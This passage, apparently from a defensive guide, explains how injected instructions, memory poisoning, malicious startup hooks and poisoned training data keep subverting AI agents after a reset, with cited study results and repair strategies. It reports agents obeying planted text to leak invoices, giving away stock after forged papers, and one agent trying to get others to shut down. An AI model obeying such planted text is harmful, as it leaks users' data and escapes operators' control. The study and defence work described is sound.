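Separate evidence suggests that training can change the inclination in roughly this way. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The training lowered the model's starting probability of unsafe behavior, but enough examples in the context still brought the behavior out. In the formula, training made *b* more negative, but the examples still added up. The illustration assumes that harmful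 training can push *b* the other way.

Arora and colleagues do not claim that language models really reason by weighing prior odds against evidence, and other curves fitted their data about as well. In small models that they built for the purpose, one common training method changed more than the starting odds. Real training might alter γ as well as *b*, so that each example counts for more.

### What the new session leaves in place

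In late 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal tested Claudius, an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine in their newsroom and took requests over Slack. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock. It also gave away a PlayStation 5 that the journalists had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes", according to the article as kept by the AI Incident Database. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports losses of more than $1,000 within three weeks. A new session would have cleared the journalists' arguments from the context, but it would not have recovered the stock or the money.

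Ending the accounts agent's session also doesn't undo what it has already done. Copies that have reached the supplier's mailbox stay there, and any payments it approved because of the emails may already have cleared. The company has to review the recorded tool calls and deal with each one separately. It should start where the first persuasive email entered the context, which may be well before the first visible leak, since the agent's behavior can keep changing long after it has stated its new position.

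Messages to other agents need the same attention. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that Anthropic followed the first round with a new version in which a second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised Claudius as chief executive. According to the Journal's article, which To Vima republished, a reporter then gave Claudius forged papers stating that the business existed to spread fun, and notes of an invented board meeting that had suspended Seymour's authority. Claudius passed the news to Seymour, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

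After that exchange the forged decision was in two contexts. Restarting Claudius alone would have left it in Seymour's, and Seymour could have passed it back. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks this kind of spread, following how one agent's attempt to change the others' views travels, competes with rival views or dies out. In practice, a repair should end the sessions of the persuaded agent and every agent that received a message from it, preferably at the same time.

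The persuasion can also spread through files, though more slowly. If the accounts agent has saved a procedure called "Invoice archiving" in a shared folder, the file will still be there after the restart, and another agent may read and follow it. As with the other stores, the company should copy the file before removing it.

The model also remains susceptible after the session ends. The vending machine agent gave its goods away once, then did so again under a supervisor whose job was to prevent it. This was not a clean test of a reset, because Anthropic had changed the setup between the two episodes and the reporters used new material the second time. Anthropic and its partner Andon also suggested that an overfull context window might have contributed. In its account of the project's second phase, Anthropic wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remains wide.

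The susceptibility is in the weights, so every copy of the model starts with it. If the company runs twenty accounts agents and restarts the one that leaked, all twenty are still as open to the supplier's emails as that one was. Suppose the emails persuade a fresh session to leak only 5 percent of the time. If the supplier sends the same emails to 50 separate sessions, and each session responds independently, the chance that at least one starts leaking is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent.

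Before the agent goes back to work, the company therefore has to keep the emails away from it or limit what it can do after reading them. Blocking the supplier's address stops those emails but not the same argument from someone else. A second agent supervising the first may help, but Seymour read the same kind of forged evidence as Claudius and was persuaded too. A mail server rule that rejects any outside recipient the company hasn't approved is more dependable, because the arguments in the emails have no effect on it. The agent would be just as easy to persuade, but it couldn't email copies of the invoices to an unapproved recipient outside the company.

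## Clearing persistent memory and configuration

Closing a session does not remove any of the supplier's text that the agent has already saved. Suppose a line in the supplier's PDF described the outside address as the company's invoice archive, and the accounts agent ended the job by saving the note "Copy supplier invoices to the archive address." The next session starts with an empty context, but the software fetches the note because the task concerns invoices, and the leak resumes even if someone has deleted the PDF.

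### How one planted text outlives its session

An agent with persistent memory works in a cycle of retrieving, acting and writing. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two functions. With *m* for memory, as before, and *t* for the number of the session, they amount to

rₜ = R(mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

mₜ = U(mₜ₋₁, sₜ)

Before session *t*, the retrieval function R uses the request xₜ to pick notes from the memory that the previous session left, and the software places those notes, rₜ, in the context. After the session, the update function U revises the memory using sₜ, the record of what the agent read and did. The supplier's line enters memory through *s* in one session and returns to the context through *r* in later ones. If the agent acts on the line, U also processes the record of that action and may add a second note, such as "Invoice 4471 filed and copied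 to archive."

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which text enters memory:

- Explicit instruction: a document tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- Standing policy: the startup instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems useful, and a plain statement about an invoice archive seems useful.
- Compaction: the software has the model summarize a session that is ending or has grown too long, and the summary includes the address.
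- Experience turned into procedure: the agent writes up a finished task as a reusable set of steps, extra recipient included.

An attack is harder to recognize when it contains no explicit instruction. Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection detectors on incoming text. The best one, used as supplied, caught 84 percent of the attacks that contained telltale wording but only 43 percent of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience. A person checking the agent's notes for anything suspicious will probably have similar trouble.

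How freely an agent writes and loads its notes strongly affects whether planted text enters memory and influences later sessions. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same model. Planted text entered memory in 34 percent of tests on OpenClaw and 67 percent on HERMES. Once stored, it influenced a later session on a related subject in 17 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 65 percent on HERMES. HERMES puts its stored memory into the startup prompt of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves its notes only when the model calls a search tool. The contrast between the two designs is more informative than the exact rates, because the study used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and often gave the agent the planted text directly.

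### One planted text over many sessions

Yang and colleagues followed planted text for longer. They built 155 task sequences of 3 to 60 sessions each, in which an agent handled office work, travel, banking or Slack messages. The agent did one kind of work in 93 sequences and switched among all four in 31. The last 31 repeated the mixed sequences after about 50 ordinary conversations had been added to the agent's memory. Every session started with a fresh context, so earlier text could return only through memory.

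The researchers planted text in one tool result, normally in the first session, and did not intervene again. In the banking tasks, the text was meant to make the agent transfer $10 to a particular account. They tested five open-source memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives percentages for the sequences with one kind of work. The last column is for versions of the text tuned to each memory system.

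| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions with misbehavior | Later sessions with misbehavior, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

The presence of planted text in an agent's memory is a poor predictor of harm. Graphiti stored the text almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions, because it saves whole sessions and returns short facts extracted from them. In one inspected run, the store held the planted text word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it. An operator who tests such an agent and sees no leak therefore can't conclude that its memory is free of planted text.

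Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where a later session retrieves an entry written in the original session, from propagation, where it retrieves an entry that the system wrote or rewrote afterwards. Adding up their categories, between 18 percent (Graphiti) and 40 percent (A-MEM) of the sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one of these newer entries. With the tuned text, the range was 37 to 63 percent. In those sessions, planted text would still have reached the context even if someone had deleted the original entries just beforehand. To prevent simple recopying, the benchmark kept retrieved notes out of the record that the memory system saves, so the text might spread faster in an agent without that precaution.

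The effect usually weakened with time. In the mixed sequences, misbehavior was less common more than 30 sessions after the planting than in the first 10 for every system except Letta, which stayed at around 15 percent throughout. Letta supplies a block of core memory in every session, so a note that reaches the block doesn't depend on retrieval. Only six of the 31 mixed sequences run long enough to be included in the over-30 figure, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

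The 50 earlier conversations weakened the attack further. They hardly affected whether the systems stored the planted text, but the share of later sessions that retrieved it fell from 74 to 44 percent in Memora and from 56 to 8 percent in Letta. Misbehavior fell from 14.3 percent of later sessions to zero in Letta, and from 2.7–8.4 percent to 1.5–5.3 percent in the other four systems. Low rates per session still add up over a run, and in 45 percent of the Memora runs with a full memory, the agent misbehaved in at least one later session.

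A freshly wiped agent may be easier to subvert than one with months of legitimate notes, because a newly planted note has little to compete with in an empty memory. This pattern did not hold in every system. When the researchers planted the tuned text halfway through a sequence instead of at the start, misbehavior fell sharply in Letta but rose slightly in Mem0, from 21 to 25 percent.

### Storing a note and acting on it

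In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the two stages separately across six models. For the first stage, they used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory about the user, and counted how often the model saved the memory. For the second, they placed false memories among ordinary ones and gave the agent a new task. The table gives percentages for models that write their own notes. The last two columns cover tasks in which the software had already put the false memory in the context.

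| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false memory aimed at actions | Acted on it in a related task | Acted on it in an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 83 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 60 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 89 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 82 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 80 | 11 |

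These rates are much higher than MemoryDojo's partly because they come from related tasks, while MemoryDojo averages over every later task. A separate model that selected memories for the agent also picked the false one far more often for related tasks (94 to 98 percent) than for unrelated ones (13 to 18 percent). A false note about invoices will therefore do most of its damage while the agent handles invoices, and a test that asks the agent to book travel may miss it.

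Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the memories meant to influence its actions, but once they were in its context, it acted on 60 percent of them in related tasks. If a company switches to a model that is careful about what it saves, the new model could therefore still act on memories the old one stored. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that, with all the stages combined, an attack on a related agent task succeeds in 3 to 66 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

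An attacker can plant such a note by email. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent messages to office assistants that save information from a user's inbox. One message contained a false notice that a colleague's address had changed. Across five agent designs and four models, the assistants stored the planted information about 98 percent of the time, and it affected a later request about 60 percent of the time.

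### The same exposure with and without memory

Suppose the accounts agent encounters a planted instruction in 5 percent of its sessions, and a quarter of those instructions succeed. The 5 percent is invented, but the quarter is close to the result in MemoryDojo, where the untuned text worked immediately in 21 to 25 percent of the sessions in which the agent first encountered it. If the company resets all the agent's state after every session, the agent is subverted in 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25 percent of sessions.

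Now suppose the agent keeps every compromise and acts on it from then on. It is still clean after *n* sessions only if it escaped every time, so the chance that it has been turned is

1 − (1 − 0.0125)ⁿ

For *n* = 60 this is about 53 percent. The agent without memory has the same chance of being subverted at least once in 60 sessions, but each time the effect ends with the session. The expected amount of misbehavior is the sum of the chances of misbehavior in each session. With a scheduled wipe, it falls between the amounts for an agent with persistent memory and one without.

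| Memory wiped | Chance of being turned in session 60 | Expected number of turned sessions out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| After every session | 1.25% | 0.75 |
| After every 20 sessions | 22% | 7.3 |
| Never | 53% | 18.1 |

The arithmetic describes the worst case, in which every compromise persists. In MemoryDojo, most planted notes did not cause misbehavior in every later session, and their influence faded in most systems. The arithmetic also treats sessions as independent, but a supplier who sends one bad invoice may well send more.

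### Wiping, restoring and removing selectively

Suppose the accounts agent has written 600 notes, five a day for 120 working days. It read the supplier's PDF on day 80, the first visible leak came on day 100, and an employee noticed it on day 120. The company has already copied the memory as evidence.

A full wipe deletes all 600 notes, so it removes planted notes however well they are disguised, and nobody has to work out which ones they are. It also deletes everything the agent had learned, including which suppliers send duplicate invoices and who approves what.

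Restoring a snapshot from the end of day 79 keeps 395 notes and loses the 205 written since. Choosing the date is difficult because a planted note can have no visible effect until a matching request arrives, which may take a long time. A company that goes by the first visible leak would pick the day 99 snapshot, which already contains the planted note. The operator has to look for the session in which the agent first read the text, and choose an older snapshot if the records don't clearly identify that session.

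Deleting only the offending note preserves almost all of the agent's memory, but it can fail. By day 120 the agent may have written up its filing routine as a procedure, logged dozens of "archived" invoices and summarized them all at month's end. Any of these records could lead it to send more copies. The agent may also find several notes that agree more persuasive than one, because, as Yang and colleagues suggest, they make the instruction look like an established requirement.

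Selective removal tries to delete the planted note and everything derived from it. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes a system in which every stored item lists the items it came from. The operator marks the source, such as the reading of the PDF, and the software follows the links to withdraw every note and summary derived from it. Some of those items also contain legitimate information, so the software reruns the steps that wrote them, leaving out the bad input. The month-end summary would keep the supplier's payment terms but lose the archive address.

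Uyar compared the remedies on eight chains of tasks, using a rule-based stand-in for the language model. Without a repair, the planted instruction always worked in the later session. A full reset stopped it but kept none of the useful facts. Rolling memory back to a checkpoint and replaying everything after it also stopped the attack, and the agent then answered 75 percent of the questions about earlier facts correctly. This took 17 model calls. Selective removal had the same result with 9 calls when the memory consisted of separate notes.

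With a running summary, which the software keeps rewriting, selective removal was never safe, so the system fell back on the full replay. Withdrawing the descendants without rerunning anything kept none of the useful facts, so most of the benefit came from the replay. Uyar then tried selective removal on a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, in two of the chains, and it stopped the attack and kept the useful facts in all six attempts.

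| Remedy | Notes lost in the example | What the operator must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wipe | 600 | Where all the notes are | The text returns from outside the memory |
| Snapshot | 205 | When the agent first read the text | The snapshot is too recent |
| Deleting the first bad note | 1 | Which note it is | Later notes repeat the instruction |
| Selective removal with replay | A few | The source, and the origin of every note | The records of origin are incomplete |

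Selective removal is the best choice in theory, but few operators can use it today. Uyar's guarantee depends on someone having already identified the source and on complete records of origin. Dash and colleagues found no robust way to track where notes came from in current systems, and a company can't work out afterwards where six months of notes came from. Without those records, the practical choice is between restoring an old snapshot and doing a full wipe. An employee could then check each of the few notes worth keeping against a source outside the agent, such as the supplier contract, and copy them back by hand.

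A harmless note in an agent's memory can also point to something harmful. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty researchers try to subvert agents built on OpenClaw. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to write a "constitution" with him and save a link to it in its memory. The document was on a public site where the researcher could keep editing it. He later added special days on which Ash was to behave unusually, and on one of them Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, and the researcher reworded the instruction until it complied. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

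The link in Ash's memory stayed the same while the instructions behind it changed, so comparing the memory with an old copy would have found nothing wrong. Restoring a snapshot that contained the link would have restored the researcher's control. The agents had far more freedom than OpenClaw's security advice allows, but any agent that saves links can have the same problem. An operator reviewing an agent's notes should treat a link to a page that outsiders can edit as a planted instruction, even if the page looks harmless at the time.

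None of these remedies makes the agent less likely to save the same text again. If the supplier's PDF is still in the invoices folder, the next session may put the note back. Instructions not to save memories from outside documents help some models more than others. Pulipaka and colleagues found that one carefully tuned set of instructions cut the rate of storing false preferences and beliefs to 6 percent in Kimi K2.6. When they adapted the attack to those instructions, the rate went back up to 65 percent, but it stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

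### Startup files and hooks

Wiping the notes leaves the configuration unchanged, and the two can be hard to tell apart. OpenClaw loads its operating instructions, its description of the user and similar files on every turn, and Shapira and colleagues note that the agent can edit all of them. If the accounts agent had added the archive address to its operating instructions, the leak would continue even after the company emptied the memory folder.

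The agent's software runs some configuration without involving the model. A session-start hook, for example, is a command that the software runs whenever a session begins. According to the security firm Tenable, developers use these hooks in Claude Code and Gemini CLI to prepare their working environment, load credentials and check tool versions. The software runs a malicious hook in the same way, so the model has no opportunity to refuse it.

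Mini Shai-Hulud, the May 2026 worm that wrote itself into coding agents' startup settings, used these hooks. Attackers planted it in software packages after taking over the accounts or release systems of legitimate projects. Once a developer installed an infected package, the worm collected passwords and access keys. It also added a hook to Claude Code's settings and a similar task in the code editor VS Code that runs when someone opens the project folder. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that opening an affected project with Claude Code restarts the credential theft, with nothing visible in the terminal.

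The worm then searched the machine for other projects and copied its startup entries into them. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* counts more than 170 affected packages from May 11, while Matsuoka gives about 323 for the campaign. According to Microsoft (2026), GitHub removed 640 malicious packages and cancelled 61,274 access tokens for publishing packages. The code Microsoft analyzed quit unless it was on one of GitHub's Linux build servers, but Sonar describes it running from a developer's coding agent. A company that used an affected package should therefore check both its GitHub builds and its developers' coding agents.

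This attack did not depend at all on persuading the model. A new session, a memory wipe or new weights would have left the hook in place, so the repair required rebuilding the configuration.

The order of the repair also matters. Responders normally revoke stolen credentials early in containment, but this worm left behind a program that checked whether one of the stolen tokens still worked. BeyondMachines' *TanStack npm Packages Compromised in "Mini Shai-Hulud" Supply Chain Attack* warns that revoking the token could make the program delete the user's home directory. It advises stopping the program first, then removing the hooks, and only then changing the credentials.

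### Backups and synchronized agents

Rebuilding from an infected copy can bring the infection back. Developers often keep an agent's settings in the same repository as their code, so that is the obvious place to look for clean originals. But Backslash Security found that the worm committed its startup files to every branch it could reach on GitHub. A developer who erased the laptop and downloaded the project again could reinstall the hook. The operator should compare the settings with a version from before the infection, and clean every branch before anyone downloads the project.

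Other agents and memory backups carry the same risk. If twenty accounts agents share a folder of notes, wiping one achieves little, because its next synchronization restores the archive note from the other nineteen. For the same reason, cleaning them one at a time can go on indefinitely.

Separate groups of agents can also keep each other contaminated. In an invented example, suppose each contaminated accounts agent passes the note to an average of 0.6 other accounts agents and 0.5 purchasing agents before someone cleans it, and each contaminated purchasing agent passes it to 0.6 other purchasing agents and 0.5 accounts agents. Within either group alone, the note would die out because each carrier produces fewer than one new carrier. With the groups connected, each carrier produces 1.1 new carriers, so after ten rounds there are about 2.6 times as many as at the start. If the company cuts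 the connection, the rate drops to 0.6, and after ten rounds less than 1 percent of the original number remain. In a less symmetrical example from Matsuoka, isolation and limits on persistence together reduce the combined rate from 1.092 to 0.381.

During containment, the company therefore has to cut synchronization for every agent that shares notes or settings with the accounts agent, and keep it cut until all of them are clean. The company should also stop the agents from writing to their own startup files. In AgentWorm, an experiment that Matsuoka reviews, a single message spread from agent to agent by changing their startup files, and the spread stopped when the researchers confined the agents to a sandbox.

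## When a passing influence is trained into the weights

Suppose the company has closed the accounts agent's sessions, wiped its notes and rebuilt its startup files, and the leak has stopped. Two weeks later the company deploys a new version of the model, and the agent starts copying invoices to the outside address again. Its context and memory are clean, but the company trained the new version on transcripts the software had saved of every job during the original leak.

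One round of such training takes the current weights θₖ and a set of records Dₖ and produces new weights:

θₖ₊₁ = T(θₖ, Dₖ)

If the training data Dₖ includes sessions in which planted text misled the agent, training can carry the subversion from the context into the weights θ. Once that happens, clearing sessions and memory no longer removes it. Researchers have shown this happening through users' ratings, recordings of agents at work, and factual claims that a model learns as they arrive.

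### Ratings from ordinary users

Many providers let users rate a model's answers and periodically train the model on those ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user with no special access could use the ratings to change a model for everyone. The model writes the answers used in training, but the user can phrase requests so that it sometimes gives a false answer, and then approve only the false ones.

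The main experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from single approvals and disapprovals. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, with a rating *f* of +1 or −1, KTO tries to lower

1 − σ(fβ(r − z)), where r = log [p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ₀)]

Here θ₀ is the weights before training, so *r* measures how much more likely the answer has become. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and *z* is a reference level. An approval rewards a higher *r*, whether or not the answer is true. In the experiments, the false answer also appeared in response to plainly worded questions, even though training had paired it with the user's odd phrasing, which is part of *x*.

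Hillel and colleagues simulated the log of ratings rather than attacking a live service. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5 percent of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51 percent, or 65 percent if the attacker's requests had included the test question. The rate for false financial headlines rose from 34 to about 81 percent. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would not have detected the attack.

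Free-form answers were harder to change. The model used the insecure code the attacker favored in 60 percent of its solutions, but on the invented animal and the headlines it returned to its original answers whenever the training set had 5,000 ratings or fewer. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it produced false content in only 16 percent of answers. It seems easier to strengthen something a model already does occasionally, such as skipping a security check, than to teach it a new fact. Adding a recipient to an email is probably more like writing insecure code than learning about an invented animal.

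A provider can't rely on other users' ratings to dilute the attacker's. In the multiple-choice tests, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings and much less on their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time. But the training method mattered more than the paper acknowledges. Under DPO, a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the effect was about 11 percent in multiple-choice tests and 5 percent in free-form answers, which Hillel and colleagues call comparable. Commercial providers may also filter ratings in ways the study couldn't test.

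### Recorded work used as training data

Developers often build a cheap agent by having a stronger one, the teacher, carry out thousands of tasks. They then use the recordings for supervised fine-tuning of a smaller model, the student. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted instructions where the teacher would come across them, a technique they call environment poisoning. It works in four steps:

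1. The teacher opens a web page or calls a tool that contains the planted instruction.
2. It obeys, sending the user's data to an outside server, and carries on with the task.
3. The collection software keeps the recording, because the work looks good.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the student to imitate the recording, leak included.

The attacker does not need access to the training set. Boisvert and colleagues tried such an attack on two standard benchmarks: τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to serve retail customers, and WebArena, where it works on simulated websites.

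| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training records | about 4,000 | about 54,000 |
| Contaminated records | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success rate before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success rate after training | 100% | 91.7% |
| Tasks completed before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The planted instruction was also the trigger in the tests, so the success rates measure how often the students obeyed it when it was present. Training turned an instruction the students usually ignored into one they nearly always followed. The students also became much better at their tasks, which would encourage a developer to release them.

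The accounts agent may learn different behavior depending on whether the transcripts include the hidden line from the PDF. If they do, the model learns to leak when it sees that line. If the software strips hidden text before training, the examples pair ordinary-looking invoices with leaks, and the model could learn to leak invoices in general. The same could happen with the supplier's persuasive emails if the company trains on the agent's actions but not on the conversation that led to them. Boisvert and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how supervised fine-tuning works.

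Screening missed many of the contaminated records. The WebArena recordings had already passed through one model that assigned each a goal and another that discarded poor work. Boisvert and colleagues then tried four models built to flag harmful content. The best one caught 69 percent of the contaminated web records but missed more than 370. On τ-Bench, the best caught 21 percent and wrongly flagged half the clean records.

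The poisoned records that remain after some are removed can still be enough to install a backdoor. In separate τ-Bench tests, the researchers added poisoned records directly to the training set. Forty had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1 percent, and 100 produced 97 percent. Because the threshold is so sharp, removing half the poisoned records might prevent the backdoor entirely or make almost no difference. An operator cannot know in advance where the threshold lies for a different model and task.

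### Testing claims before the model learns them

A developer could instead check each item before training the model on it. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested several such checks on models that learn from a stream of short factual claims. They kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's output. The stream mixed 400 true facts about invented people with false claims about those people and about real subjects the model already knew.

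Some continual-learning systems save effort by training only on inputs to which the model gives a low probability. These almost inevitably include lies about familiar facts. A model trained with this rule alone came to assert 99 to 100 percent of such lies, compared with 89 percent for one trained on the same number of claims picked at random.

The most effective check was a judge, a second model that had to approve each claim and could see a trusted source for some of them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge and had sources for half the invented people, it approved about 2 of roughly 170 lies in each run. After learning, the student asserted no more lies than before. But the judge also rejected almost every true claim that lacked a source, around half of all the true claims.

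A check that needs less compute is to test whether a claim contradicts the original model's beliefs. The table shows the percentage of claims that this check and phi4, a smaller judge, each kept out of training.

| Type of claim | Conflict with the model's beliefs | Judge (phi4) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a familiar fact | 76 | 94 |
| Lie about an unfamiliar person | 29 | 99.5 |
| True new fact, with a source | 27 | 1 |
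| True new fact, no source | 27 | 100 |
| True change to a familiar fact, with a source | 75 | 70 |

The conflict check would probably let through the supplier's statement that the company's invoice archive is at a certain address, because the model has no information about the archive. A judge would probably reject the statement for lack of a source, unless the supplier can also plant a notice that confirms the address.

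Metales and Grabenheinrich measured how much damage planted sources can do. They let claims that contradicted the model bypass the judge if a trusted source agreed, which cut the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims from 44 to 24. When the attacker supplied matching sources for 30 percent of the lies about familiar facts, the number rose to 65, higher than the 41 with the judge alone.

The researchers had expected to rely on a check that tested the model on 200 unrelated facts after each batch of claims and undid the update if the answers had got worse, but it failed to keep lies out. With a judge that was right 60 percent of the time, lies made up 22.0 percent of learned claims with the check and 22.2 percent without it. A lie about one person barely affects answers about anything else, so the check mostly slowed learning down. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and the claims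 were single sentences, so these figures may not apply to the instructions and procedures an agent picks up at work.

### When no defense can guarantee recovery

If an attacker keeps poisoning the data, a model may never settle on the right answer, however carefully it is trained. Hu and Duan (2026) prove this in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* for methods that train on one batch of data after another and penalize large changes to the weights.

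Their proof uses a model with a single number to learn. Suppose that number is the usual payment term, 30 days, and the attacker adds 10 days to every batch. Call the attacker's shift Δ and the model's average error after batch *t* eₜ. Then

eₜ = c eₜ₋₁ + (1 − c)Δ, so after T batches e_T = Δ + cᵀ(e₀ − Δ)

The constant *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the model gives its old estimate. If it starts at zero days (e₀ = −30) with *c* = 0.8, its error after 20 batches is 10 − 0.8²⁰ × 40, or about 9.5 days, which puts its estimate of the payment term at almost 40 days. With *c* = 1, the attacker would have no effect, but the model would never learn anything. No value in between lets the model learn from the true data without also absorbing the planted shift, because both enter the estimate in the same way.

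Hu and Duan prove that a model can recover from a limited number of attacks, however large, and from frequent noise of limited size. They find no guarantee of recovery when an attacker keeps shifting a fixed proportion of batches in one direction. They also find none when the attacker keeps adding random noise that averages to zero, if the noise can grow at least in proportion to the number of batches. Their defense against occasional attacks compares consecutive weight updates and discards the latest two when the change is unusually large. In image-recognition tests with 10 of 100 batches poisoned, it caught every attack.

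A supplier who misleads the agent in one month is therefore easier to deal with than one who does so every month. But the theorem is about a model's overall accuracy. A backdoor can leave that accuracy unchanged, and planting one took only 100 records on τ-Bench, so an occasional attack isn't necessarily harmless.

### The quarantine window

A saved transcript doesn't affect the weights until a training run uses it. Until then, the company can keep the influence out of the weights by excluding the transcript from training. The invoice leak is an example, with the same intervals as in the discussion of memory. The agent began work on June 1 and read the PDF on its 80th working day, September 18.

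| Date | Event | What still prevents the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| September 18 | The agent reads the PDF and saves a note | Removing the PDF and the note |
| October 16 | The first leak occurs, and the software saves the transcript | Quarantining transcripts, and removing the note to stop new leaks |
| November 13 | An employee notices, and the company clears sessions and memory | Quarantining transcripts |
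| November 23 | Training starts on the saved transcripts | Stopping the run and restarting it without them |
| November 30 | The new model enters service, and the leak resumes | Nothing, because the company now has to repair the weights |

Clearing the agent on November 13 ends the visible problem, and the company is most likely to forget the transcripts then. Suppose the agent handled 35 jobs a day and, from October 16, leaked 10 invoices a day. By November 13, 210 of its 4,200 transcripts, or 5 percent, contain a leak. Boisvert and colleagues reached a 100 percent success rate on τ-Bench with the same share.

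Unlike the screening models in that experiment, the company knows the outside address and can search for it. A search would find the 210 leaks but not other work that the planted note may have influenced. Quarantining everything since September 18 is safer, and would cover 1,435 transcripts, about a third of the total. The quarantine also has to cover anything made from those transcripts, such as summaries, finished training examples and employees' ratings. The ratings are unreliable because an employee who saw a correctly filed invoice may well have approved the session that leaked it.

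A shorter training cycle leaves less time. If the company had also trained on October 30, after the day's work, that run would have included 110 leaking transcripts, two weeks before anyone noticed the leak. Let *D* be the number of days between the first leak and its discovery, *T* the number of days between training runs, and *H* a minimum waiting period before a run may use any transcript. If the first leak is equally likely to fall anywhere in the training cycle, the chance that no leaking transcript has reached the weights by the time of discovery is

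(H + T − D) / T

with results below 0 counted as 0 and above 1 as 1. In the example *D* is 28. Without a waiting period, the chance is 69 percent for training every 90 days and 7 percent for training every 30 days. A 30-day waiting period raises both to 100 percent, though a leak that goes unnoticed for longer could still get through.

Waiting means the weights are always a month out of date. Metales and Grabenheinrich have proposed, but not tested, a way to reduce this drawback. New claims would stay in an erasable memory, with a record of where they came from, until enough independent sources confirmed them. The agent could presumably use a claim in the meantime, and the operator could delete it if it turned out to be false. A planted claim could still do harm while in memory, but it would be much easier to remove.

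### Weight updates during a session

Some methods leave no such window because they change the weights while the agent is working. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) studies a model whose base weights θ stay fixed while an adapter φ changes after every message from the user. If qₜ is the message at turn *t* and U is the training step,

φ₀ = 0 and φₜ = U(φₜ₋₁, qₜ)

Each message thus affects the model in two ways, as text in the context and as training data for φ. If someone deletes a harmful message partway through the conversation, its effect on φ remains. Ending the session removes that effect because the next session starts from φ₀ = 0.

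That reset works only if the software keeps φ separate and discards it. If the service saves φ for the user's next visit, the new session starts with the old influence. If it merges φ into θ, the influence reaches everyone who uses the model. A hash check on the base weights would miss a saved adapter because the base file doesn't change, so an investigator has to find out whether one exists and treat it as a separate place where the influence can persist.

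Other designs also let what a model reads change its weights. S&P Global (2026) describes NVIDIA research in which a model keeps training on the text it is reading. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes generating part of a model's weights from live data. The system would keep a running estimate of what it has learned from the session and use it to keep recalculating those weights. A reset would then have to erase the estimate as well as the conversation, or the model could rebuild the same weights.

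### Which deployed systems learn from use

As of late 2026, few deployed systems continually update their weights from what they encounter in use. S&P Global reports that most keep the weights frozen while the model runs. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes this partly to worries about poisoning, auditing and rollback.

Periodic retraining on saved records is easier to find, and companies sell tools for it. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* offers to capture agents' transcripts and logs for fine-tuning. Datawizz (2026) sells a service that turns prompts, tool calls and user feedback into training examples, and describes the usual practice as occasional retraining on a schedule. An operator who uses such a tool has time to quarantine records before the next training run, provided someone knows when it starts.

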